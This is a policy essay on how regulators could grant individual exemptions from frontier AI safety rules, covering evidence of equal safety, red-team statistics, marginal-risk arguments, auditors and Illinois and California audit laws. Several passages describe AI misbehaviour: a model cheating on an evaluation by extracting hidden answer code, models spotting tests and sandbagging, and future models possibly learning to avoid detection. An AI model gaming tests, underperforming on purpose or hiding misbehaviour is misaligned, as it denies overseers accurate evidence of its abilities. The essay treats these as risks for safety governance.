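- A decision about one company can be valuable inside information for its competitors and investors.
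- The companies with the best lawyers can get relief and stop pressing for a better rule, which then stays in force for everyone else.

The last of these is the hardest to notice, because each decision may be reasonable. ACUS observed that an exceptions process tends to deal with anomalies and emergencies instead of typical situations, and that the energy department's office concentrated more on the hardship of individual firms than on the industry or consumers. An AI regulator with a sound safety test could make the same mistake by correctly exempting twenty harmless models, one at a time, without ever asking whether the threshold that covered them was in the wrong place.

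## What evidence could show that a frontier model is equally safe?

An AI developer that claims its model is equally safe has to submit evidence, whereas oil refineries and chemical plants could get exemptions without submitting any evidence about safety. What counts as good evidence depends on what the regulator compares the model with.

### Equal to what?

Safety rules come in roughly three kinds:

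- An outcome rule limits the harm itself. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, give an example from American aviation, where a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight hour.
- A safeguard rule requires a particular protection, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons.
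- A process rule requires an activity, such as testing a model, hiring an auditor or writing a safety framework.

An outcome rule sets a limit on risk, so any design whose risk is below that limit is equivalent, though this may be hard to prove. For a safeguard rule, the regulator first has to decide what the safeguard is supposed to prevent. If the rule requires a filter, for example, the developer can then compare how often that filter and its own alternative let harmful requests through.

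Equivalence is hardest to define for a rule that requires a process, such as testing or an audit. Testing makes a model safer only if it finds a danger and the developer acts on it. A good test and a useless one give the same result on a harmless model, so a regulator can only compare them on dangerous models. A developer could train a model to have a dangerous ability and hide it, then see which test finds it, but a test that finds planted abilities may still miss others. An audit also affects how staff behave because they know someone will check their work, and no experiment on a model can measure that.

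Most frontier AI duties are of this kind. CSIS identifies four that are common across state and international laws: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. The first three are processes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits, based partly on how much non-public information the auditors see and how much they have to take on trust. A regulator could check the level of two audits and treat them as equivalent if the levels match, though it still wouldn't know how many dangers either audit would catch.

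The regulator also has to choose a baseline, and the options answer different questions.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same model under the full rule | Does the alternative protect people as well as the rule would? | Someone has to estimate the effect of measures the developer doesn't want to use |
| The developer's previous model | Have this company's models become more dangerous? | The previous model may have been unsafe |
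| A competitor's model | Is this model worse than others on the market? | The least careful company sets the standard |
| The world before modern AI | How much danger does the model add to older tools? | Nobody can observe that world any longer |
| A fixed limit on harm | Is the risk acceptable? | Nobody can yet measure the risk reliably |

AI companies use several of these baselines and often don't state which. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This works when existing systems are known to be safe. But as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) remark in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more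 deaths.

For an exemption, the right baseline is normally the same model under the full rule, because the regulator wants to know what the public would lose if the developer stopped following the rule. This baseline works poorly for the hypothetical biology developer, because the required written questions are useless for its model. Its baseline should be what the questions achieve for the chatbots they were written for.

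### Arguing that the model can't cause the harm

A low-hazard showing rests on what safety researchers call an inability argument. Under the strict definition in *Safety Cases* (2024), the model must be unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with a lot of computing power. If that is true, the developer needs no safeguards, and it doesn't matter whether someone steals the weights.

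Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through this argument for cyberattacks:

1. The developer lists ways the model could help an attacker. One might be helping a technically trained person with no hacking experience to find flaws in a power company's software.
2. It chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that call for the same skills. These are usually puzzles in which the solver breaks into a computer system to find a hidden string of characters.
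3. It measures how well people at different skill levels do on the puzzles without the model, and sets the pass mark from their scores.
4. It tests the model, both working alone and helping a person, and shows that a non-expert who uses it still does worse than an apprentice in cybersecurity.

Every step depends on a premise that could be false. The developer may have missed a method of attack, perhaps because governments keep it secret. The developer also has a commercial reason to choose puzzles that its model is bad at. The pass mark depends on how well the human volunteers represent real attackers. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that studies of human performance need to be more rigorous before their results can be meaningfully compared with AI performance.

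Goemans and colleagues also suggest testing at least the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern for harder ones. This inference is weaker for AI than for people, because a model can fail a simple task and still solve a difficult one.

The argument probably fails most often through under-elicitation, meaning that testers don't bring out everything the model can do. Better prompts, software tools or further training can raise a model's score dramatically. Goemans and colleagues want testers to continue until they know of no other method that would predictably raise it much further. Even then, a government's hackers may have private training data that the testers lack. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

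Small doubts about each premise of a safety argument add up. If the argument relies on ten independent premises and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% (0.95^10). Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest further research on assigning probabilities to claims.

An inability argument is most convincing for a model that is far behind others in every relevant skill, and it is difficult to make for a frontier model. When Shanghai AI Laboratory tested leading models for chemical and biological risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it could not definitively rule out that most of them were in its intermediate "yellow" risk zone. The biology developer, whose model designs proteins, would find the argument no easier to make.

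### Arguing that other safeguards work as well

A developer whose model has a dangerous ability can argue that its safeguards keep people from using that ability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how an imaginary company could support this claim. The company checks customers' identities, filters requests and answers, bans suspicious accounts, and pays people who report jailbreaks. It updates its models every 24 hours to block new jailbreaks.

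The company then hires a red team, people who attack the system to find its weaknesses. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and the company records how many requests each attacker gets the model to fulfil and how long this takes. It uses the results to estimate how much the safeguards would slow down real attackers and how many would give up.

Suppose that 100 novices a year make a serious attempt to build a weapon. The figures are invented, and for simplicity the number of attempts stays the same:

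| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1 in 100 | 1.00 |
| Assistant with the required safeguards | 1 in 400 | 0.25 |
| Assistant with the developer's alternative | 1 in 500 | 0.20 |

Clymer and colleagues would subtract the existing risk of 0.10 from 0.20 and check whether the difference is below a fixed threshold. An equivalence showing also needs the 0.25. To get it, someone has to build the required safeguards, which the developer is applying to avoid using, and let a red team attack them. A regulator could save every applicant this expense by testing the required safeguards once and publishing the result, though the same filter may work better on one model than on another.

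The argument fails if the red team is less skilled or less motivated than real attackers, if it makes different requests than they would, or if the company releases the model with weaker safeguards than it tested. It also fails if the model behaves differently in the test than after release. The argument covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A developer would need a separate argument for a well-funded terrorist group, and all of these safeguards would stop working if the weights were stolen or published.

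A model may refuse every dangerous request because it lacks dangerous capabilities or because its safeguards block their use, and regulators can't tell which from the refusals alone. They should therefore ask for test results from before and after the developer added its safeguards, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends. The earlier results show what the model could do if someone broke the safeguards.

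### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the biology developer's alternative is software that screens the model's output for toxins. It makes *n* attempts to get a toxin past the software, and all of them fail. If each attempt really had a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing *n* failed attempts in a row would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

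(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 attempts to get past a model's safeguards all fail, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. To claim fewer than 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 failed attempts, which would take one expert about twelve years at one attempt per working day. A computer can generate 3,000 attempts overnight, but many will be rewordings of the same request. These count for much less than different requests because the figures assume independent attempts.

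Even a bound of 0.1% doesn't show equal safety unless the regulator knows how often the required safeguard fails. Suppose it fails on 1% of attempts, and the developer claims that its own does no worse. No finite number of trials can prove that two rates are exactly equal, so the regulator has to choose a tolerance. If it allows the alternative to be worse by no more than 0.5 percentage points, the number of trials needed for each system is about

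(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,900

The 1.645 comes from a one-sided 5% test, so an alternative exactly 0.5 points worse would have a 5% chance of passing. The 0.842 comes from 80% power, so an equal alternative would have an 80% chance of passing. The term 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 reflects the random variation in two failure rates of about 1%.

The tolerance is generous, since an increase from 1% to 1.5% means 50% more failures. Halving it to 0.25 percentage points would quadruple the trials needed to about 19,600 per system.

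The applicant has to show that the difference in safety is small, and a small study that finds "no significant difference" doesn't show this. With 200 trials each, the required filter might fail twice and the alternative six times. That difference would not be significant on an ordinary test, although the alternative failed three times as often. The applicant should also register its study in advance. If it tested ten versions of a filter that were all 0.5 points worse, and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40% (1 − 0.95^10).

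Both calculations describe the average result for attempts like the ones in the test, so neither puts a limit on how likely a determined attacker is to succeed. Such an attacker searches for an attempt that works, learns from each refusal, and may use a technique that nobody had thought of when the developer ran its trials. Once he finds a jailbreak that works on every request, he can reuse it and post it online, and the failure rate may rise from below 0.1% to nearly 100% in a day. Even an attacker who learned nothing and made a thousand independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

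Comparing two systems creates a further bias, because testers usually have attacks developed against familiar safeguards. A new safeguard may resist these because it is better, or only because nobody has yet tried to break it. A fair comparison gives separate red teams the same time and money to attack each system from scratch. It measures how much effort it takes to break each system, as Clymer and colleagues do. A regulator can learn more about an adaptive attacker from that measure than from a failure rate, but it can't show what a better team would have found.

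### Arguing that the model adds little

A developer can also argue that its model makes little difference because people can get the same help elsewhere. This is a claim about marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk under some baseline. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody has the data to estimate a model's total risk, and it is more practical to work with differences. Testers can give the same task to two groups, one with the new model and one with a search engine or an older model, and compare the results.

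Some developers already reserve the right to make this argument about their competitors. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen companies with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework at the time let it adjust its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm this rigorously, conclude that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

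According to Williams and colleagues, such a change leaves the total risk of misuse the same only if attackers already know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both together. Models with different strengths, however, may be more useful in combination. The risk of accidents also depends on the number of users, because a second chatbot that gives dangerous health advice harms people who never used the first. And if each model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two escapes is roughly 2%.

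The argument has a deeper problem if the earlier releases were unsafe. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1% a year. Company A releases a powerful model with hardly any safeguards, and the chance rises to 1.5%. Company B then releases a similar model, also with hardly any safeguards. Most would-be attackers are already using A's model, so the chance rises only to 1.55%. If both companies had used the required safeguards, the chance might have been 1.04%.

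B can truthfully say that its model added just 0.05 points. But B's model is as dangerous as A's, and if B had released first, A could have made the same argument. If A later fixes its model, B's will account for nearly all the remaining excess, although B has changed nothing. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who gets cancer after exposure at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some places would hold all of them liable.

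Small increases also accumulate across companies. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. At that rate the risk would more than triple in a year, and every company could say it had added very little. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore asks developers to state whether they compare a model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available.

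The argument has some force when nobody can reverse the earlier release. If A published its weights, people will keep their copies whatever the regulator does, and making B add safeguards may prevent few attacks. A regulator could accept the argument for help from permanently available sources, such as a textbook or published weights, and reject it for help from a competitor's hosted model, which the competitor can still fix. B would still have to show that its model is no more capable or easier to use than the published one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

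At best, the developer has shown that enforcing the rule against it would achieve little. That may be a reason for an exemption on public-interest grounds, but it doesn't show that the model is equally safe.

### When the tests themselves are unreliable

All of these arguments depend on tests of what a model can do, and such tests have become harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

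The model often cheated, more than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
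| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust. If a law exempted models with a time horizon below 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would qualify comfortably by METR's usual method, which gives 11.3 hours, with 40 hours at the top of the interval. If METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate would be well over the limit. A developer applying for the exemption would argue for the usual method.

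The right way to score a test depends on what the applicant is trying to prove. A model that breaks into the test system to get the answer to a programming task hasn't shown that it can do the task. But it has shown some skill at breaking into systems, so an applicant arguing that the model can't help with cyberattacks would be wrong to count the attempt as a failure.

METR still judged, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. That judgement seems reasonable, but it partly assumes that the new model followed the trend. A regulator considering an exemption can't rely much on a trend, because exemptions are meant for unusual models.

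METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This doesn't prove that any particular model has hidden an ability. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of deliberately underperforming, and suggested further training on the tested task as a way to expose it. But if a model can tell that it is being tested, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability, and good behaviour is weaker evidence that its safeguards will work after release.

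Fewer signs of misbehaviour may not show that a model is safer. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR warns that if future models show far fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection. It adds that traditional pre-release tests could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

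An applicant has a harder case to prove than someone trying to show that a model is dangerous. If the model completes a dangerous task once without cheating, it has the ability. A thousand failures could mean that it lacks the ability, but they could also mean that the testers used poor prompts or that the model detected the test and underperformed.

### Safety margins and inconclusive evidence

One response to unreliable tests is to require a safety margin, as California's SB 1047 would have done. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice should reflect past gaps in evaluations and the chance that people will bypass the safeguards.

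A regulator could build the margin from separate allowances. Suppose experts agree that a model able to solve 40 of 100 hacking tasks would be dangerous. The regulator might subtract 5 tasks for random variation, 10 for better tools and prompts that people may develop after release, and 5 for relevant skills that the tasks don't cover. A model would then have to solve fewer than 20 to qualify. Past experience can inform some of these numbers. If outsiders raised the scores of the last three models by 6 to 9 tasks within a year of release, an allowance of 10 is defensible.

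No margin of this kind deals with sandbagging, because a model that fails on purpose can score arbitrarily low. Setting a margin also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies and gave each less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so an applicant couldn't show that it had stayed safely below the limit.

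The evidence will often still be inconclusive, and the applicant should then normally lose. It knows the model best and, unlike the people at risk, can pay for more tests. If doubtful cases went in the applicant's favour, developers would also have a reason to test less thoroughly, since a weak test is less likely to find a danger. A developer that loses has to follow the same rule as everyone else, but it can usually still release its model.

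The main objection is that nobody has proved that the required process works. If a state can't show that its required tests catch dangerous abilities, it seems unfair to reject a developer's alternative for lack of the same proof. The objection is fair, but it doesn't justify letting the developer drop the required tests straight away. The developer could run both sets of tests on its next few models and report the results of both. This costs more for a while, but it gives the regulator evidence about the required tests that it should want anyway.

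How much proof a regulator requires should also depend on what the exemption removes. A developer that wants to replace one evaluation with another still has to look for dangers, so a regulator could accept a reasonable case that the new method is as good. A developer that wants to stop evaluating a model should need much stronger evidence, because there may then be no one checking whether the exemption was a mistake.

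If the biology developer can't prove that its screening software is good enough, refusing the exemption only means it has to answer written questions that make nobody safer. The regulator should keep the biological duty but replace the questions with biological tests.

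## Who should check an exemption, and how should it be kept under review?

Someone has to check the biology developer's tests before its exemption takes effect, and later notice if the model has changed so much that the results no longer apply. The law could leave this work to the developer or give it to an outside assessor that the developer pays, a public testing institute, or the regulator.

### Four possible reviewers

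| Reviewer | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Knows the model best, but may lack specialists in weapons or crime | None | Fastest, since it can start during training |
| Paid outside assessor | Whatever its contract or a statute provides | Can specialise and hire experts for one case | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Fairly fast, if it has staff free |
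| Public institute | Voluntary, unless a statute compels developers to cooperate | Technical staff, possibly with secret knowledge of weapons | Free of the developer's money, but open to political pressure | Depends on how many models a small staff must test |
| Regulator | Compulsory, if the statute makes it so | Good at law and procedure, often short of AI specialists | Free of the developer's money, but open to political pressure and lobbying | Slowest, because it must give notice and reasons |

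Access is the biggest practical problem for any checker other than the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI today rely on public information and products. When developers let assessors see more, they usually negotiate a private contract and can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to interview staff and to see the inside of the model, records of its training and of the company's decisions, and how the company divides its computing power.

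At the lower of their four assurance levels, the auditor can draw conclusions mainly about one system, while at the highest it can rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend level 1, which reflects the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

No outside assessor can currently guarantee that a developer hasn't hidden a bad result. If a developer applies to stop testing altogether, the reviewer should therefore run the most important tests itself instead of relying on the developer's results.

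A paid assessor also has a reason to be lenient, because a developer that expects it to refuse can hire someone else next time. Suppose each assessor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and the developer can quietly drop any assessor that seems likely to object. If the developer tries three assessors and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%.

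Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the audits of American public companies, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

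The regulator could collect a fee from the applicant and assign an assessor from an approved list. Illinois already charges large frontier developers for the cost of administering its AI law, so a fee for assessors wouldn't be a big step. This arrangement would remove most of the assessor's incentive to please the developer, though the assessor might still hope for consulting work later.

Independence is also harder to protect when the same few people move between jobs in the field. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, lists 13 authors. One has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives incident reports under that law. A member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. None of this suggests misconduct, but a strict cooling-off rule would exclude some of the best-qualified reviewers. Brundage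 and colleagues suggest that auditing organizations share specialists through subcontracts and consortia. This would help with the shortage of expertise but could spread conflicts of interest between organizations.

It would be sensible for the developer to supply the evidence, an assigned assessor or public institute to test it, and the regulator to decide. Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on how much risk the public should bear, and a laboratory has no special authority to decide that. The developer should see the draft findings so that it can correct factual errors, but shouldn't be able to change the conclusions.

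### What Illinois and California have enacted

From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer covered by Illinois law must hire an independent auditor each year. Under the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

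In this compliance audit, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially met the Act's requirements on safety frameworks and transparency. That largely means checking whether the developer followed a framework it wrote itself. A developer that set its danger thresholds much too high could still get a clean report, so the audit can't show that an alternative is equally safe.

The audit would be more useful after a regulator had granted an exemption. The auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. This assessment is evidence of the developer's fitness, a factor the hazardous cargo regulator already considers in its own field. If the developer had to write the exemption's conditions into its framework, the auditor would also check each year whether it had kept them.

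Under the Act, the auditor sees more than the state does. The developer sends the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General a redacted report, and they still get a redacted version if they ask for access. An official can't responsibly grant an exemption based on evidence that the applicant has redacted.

California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. To register, an auditor submits information such as its certifications, its procedures and the laws under which it works. The statute doesn't require the state to test an auditor's competence before registering it, although the people assigned to an audit must have the necessary skills.

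AB 1405 has more detailed conflict rules than the Illinois Act. An auditor can't review its own work, or assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the past 12 months. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version forbids them to seek or accept a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could join the company soon after approving its controls.

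The auditor gives its report to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The report must list anything the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in its evidence or access. That list would be among the most useful parts of the report for a regulator considering an exemption. But a covered audit, like the one in Illinois, examines controls needed to comply with state law, so it wouldn't normally compare the safety of two methods.

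The second law comes closer to what an exemption needs. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates because they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them. Applicants must submit their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that account for problems such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

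California lawmakers considered giving these assessors' findings more legal weight. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a 2025 draft of the bill would have let developers defend against injury lawsuits by showing that an approved organization had certified their model. A later draft reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, an audit under an identified standard is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't settle it.

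Another draft defined covered audits to include assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly analysis. That would have suited an equivalence showing better, but the final definition mentions only compliance. The law also doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organizations, and it doesn't let the state exempt a developer that does. If California later created an exemption, it could choose from a list of qualified assessors, but it would still need to give them a right of access and decide what they had to prove.

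MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards future audit requirements. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimated cost to the state of $5 million to $10 million a year for a 2025 version of the registry. Reviewing exemption applications would require more technical staff than keeping a registry.

### A public procedure for deciding

ACUS set out its advice on waivers in Recommendation 2017-7. An AI regulator that followed ACUS would do roughly this:

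1. Ask for public comments on its proposed criteria, then publish them with instructions for applicants.
2. Let a developer apply by showing that its conduct will achieve the same purpose as full compliance.
3. Ask for public comments on the application before approving it.
4. Treat similar applicants alike, unless there are extenuating circumstances.
5. Announce how long the exemption lasts.
6. Publish written reasons, with some representative cases so that other developers can judge whether they would qualify.
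7. Consider changing the rule if it keeps granting the same exemption.

ACUS asks agencies only to "consider" or "endeavor" to do several of these things. A legislature that made them mandatory would also have to specify who should test the applicant's evidence, what conditions to impose and when to revoke an exemption, because the recommendation doesn't discuss these. ACUS even allows an indefinite exemption as long as the agency announces it, which would be a mistake for a product that its maker keeps retraining.

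Treating similar cases alike is difficult when two models trained by the same method can have different abilities. Written reasons help if they name the facts that decided the case. Suppose the regulator exempts the biology developer because it runs the model on its own servers, checks its customers and has screening software that passed a stated test. A competitor with weaker screening then knows what to improve, and one that wants to let anyone download the same kind of model can see that its case is different. The regulator should publish refusals too, since developers can learn as much from them.

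### What to publish and what to hold back

Companies have two main reasons to keep evidence secret, protecting trade secrets and preventing misuse, and a regulator should treat them differently. Disclosing a trade secret, such as how the biology developer filtered its training data, mainly harms the company, so the regulator might reasonably disclose some trade secrets if the public couldn't otherwise understand its decision. It should restrict evidence that could harm anyone, such as the sequence of a toxin the screening software missed, to people who need it.

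For the biology developer, the public file might look like this:

| Part of the file | Public version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duty lifted, conditions and expiry date | In full | Outsiders can't report a breach of a condition they don't know about |
| Assessor's identity, payment and limits on access | In full | Readers need them to judge how far to trust the findings |
| Screening tests | Number of attempts, and whether the result met the required level | Failure rates for each family of toxins would show attackers where to try |
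| Attempts that succeeded | Number, and whether the developer has fixed the weakness | The details would work as instructions |
| Training data and methods | General description | Competitors could copy the rest |

Illinois law lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. SB 813 has similar rules for the annual reports of verification organizations. These are good rules for the public version, but the regulator should get the complete file and decide which redactions to allow, so that an applicant can't hide an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret.

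Public comments will still miss anything in the withheld part of the file, so the regulator could ask a few outside experts to read all of it under a confidentiality agreement and publish a short opinion. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting some members of an audit team read sensitive material on site, and using AI to summarize information that a company can't share directly. Somebody would have to check those summaries, especially if the applicant's own model wrote them.

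### Conditions, expiry and changes to the model

An exemption should name the exact model version the reviewer tested and make the developer's promises conditions of the exemption. The biology developer would have to keep the model on its own servers, check every customer, keep its screening at least as strict as when it was tested, and keep records that let an inspector verify all this.

An exemption should also expire, perhaps after a year, so that the developer has to make its case again with current evidence. Under a permanent exemption, the regulator has to find a reason to reopen the case. But a fixed date isn't enough, because Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. They would examine slow-moving matters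 such as company governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing behaviour automatically.

A model's abilities in use can change even if the developer never retrains it. If the biology developer connects its model to software that orders DNA and runs laboratory robots, a customer with no laboratory skills may be able to do things that previously took a trained biologist. The exemption should list new tools, much cheaper access and new kinds of customer, along with retraining, as changes that require reassessment. In Illinois, a large developer describes in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new transparency report. For an exemption, the regulator should decide in advance which changes are substantial enough to require reassessment.

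The regulator can't demand a full reassessment after every change. A company that updates its safeguards daily to block new jailbreaks would constantly be reapplying, and might delay useful fixes. The company could run a fixed set of tests after each update and compare the results with those of the version the reviewer originally examined. If it compared them only with yesterday's version, small changes could add up unnoticed, as happens with medical devices.

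The testing rules also need to allow for chance failures. If a harmless update has a 2% chance of failing, a company that updates daily would fail about seven times a year. Repeating the tests after a failure, and suspending the exemption only if the model fails both times, cuts this to about once in seven years if the two results are independent. Retesting also makes it easier for a model that has become worse to pass, so the regulator might pause the new version during the second test.

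Incident reports can reveal problems that the tests missed, but current law defines incidents too narrowly. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident under Illinois law require actual harm. The developer of an exempt model should also report near misses, such as a customer getting a toxin past the screening software, even if nobody made the toxin. Illinois shortens its 72-hour reporting deadline to 24 hours if a developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and it also accepts reports from the public. Both features would suit an exemption. Public reports would help because a customer or independent researcher may notice a weakness before the developer does.

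### Ending an exemption early

A regulator should be able to revoke an exemption if the developer gave false information, broke a condition or changed the model without a required assessment. It also needs the power to do so if new evidence shows that the model is more dangerous than anyone thought, even when the developer has done nothing wrong. The car safety regulator already has this power.

If the danger is urgent, the regulator should suspend the exemption first and hear the developer's objections soon afterwards. It should give written reasons and state the test the developer must meet to get the exemption back. The government gave no such explanation when it lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in 2026. In less urgent cases, the developer could have a few weeks to respond or to start following the ordinary rule. Following the ordinary rule would be easier if the original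 exemption had required the developer to keep a plan for the change and to warn customers that the exemption might end.

An assessor can lose its approval too. Under AB 1405, California can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. Neither of the California laws specifies what happens to the auditor's earlier reports. If an exemption depended on one of those reports, a different assessor should recheck the evidence.

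### Published weights

Suspension works for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off, but not once the developer has published the weights. Anyone can then download them, run the model on other computers and share copies without telling the developer. A regulator can order the developer to take down the original, and perhaps ask large hosting sites to remove their copies, but it can't find every copy.

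Most conditions also stop working. The developer can't check customers it doesn't know about or see how they use the model, and a user can leave out the screening software or train away the model's refusals. Letting the exemption expire does little, because anyone who has the file can still run it. An incident report may help people prepare for an attack, but the attacker can still use the model.

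The regulator therefore has to decide on the evidence available before release, and that evidence should be much stronger than for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Suppose the regulator's finding of safety has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the developer hosts the model and somebody discovers the mistake after six months, the expected exposure to a dangerous model is 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025 years. If people can use published weights for ten years, it is 0.5 years, twenty times as much. To bring it back down to 0.025 years, the regulator would have to reduce the chance of error to 0.25%.

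The ten-year period is only an assumption. A published model may matter less once stronger models are available or defences have improved, but better tools and training methods may also make it more dangerous. Either way, the reviewer should test the weights as an attacker would use them, without safeguards and after further training on dangerous material, and leave a larger margin for improvements not yet invented.

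Supporters of open release can reply that publication lets far more people examine a model than any regulator could employ. This helps with research and with fixing ordinary faults. But if one of those people finds that the model can help make a weapon, the developer cannot recall the copies that others have already downloaded.

A developer could get some of that scrutiny earlier by running the model on its own servers for several months and letting outside teams retrain copies there. Ordinary customer use would be weaker evidence, because customers don't normally try to remove the safeguards. The regulator would then decide separately whether to extend the exemption to published weights.

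Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as publication, since the developer can't recall the copies. An exemption for a model on the developer's own servers should therefore still require the developer to protect the weights, unless the reviewer has found that the model would be safe even if anyone could download it.

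## When do individual showings work better than class carve-outs?

A class carve-out costs almost nothing to run once the legislature has written it, because it needs no assessor, application or yearly check of conditions. Individual exemptions are therefore worth their extra cost only if they lead to fewer or less serious mistakes. Whether they do depends mainly on how well reviewers can tell dangerous models from harmless ones, and on which developers apply.

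### Accuracy and cost

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses the economics of a closely related choice. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what people may do, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves that to be decided case by case. Rules typically cost more to write, but standards cost more for people to interpret and for judges to apply.

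A class carve-out is a rule in this sense, and an individual exemption is more like a standard, so the number of cases matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that studying a type of model well enough to write a sound carve-out costs $30 million and judging one application costs $2 million. The carve-out is then cheaper if it covers more than 15 models. Few companies train frontier models, which favours individual review.

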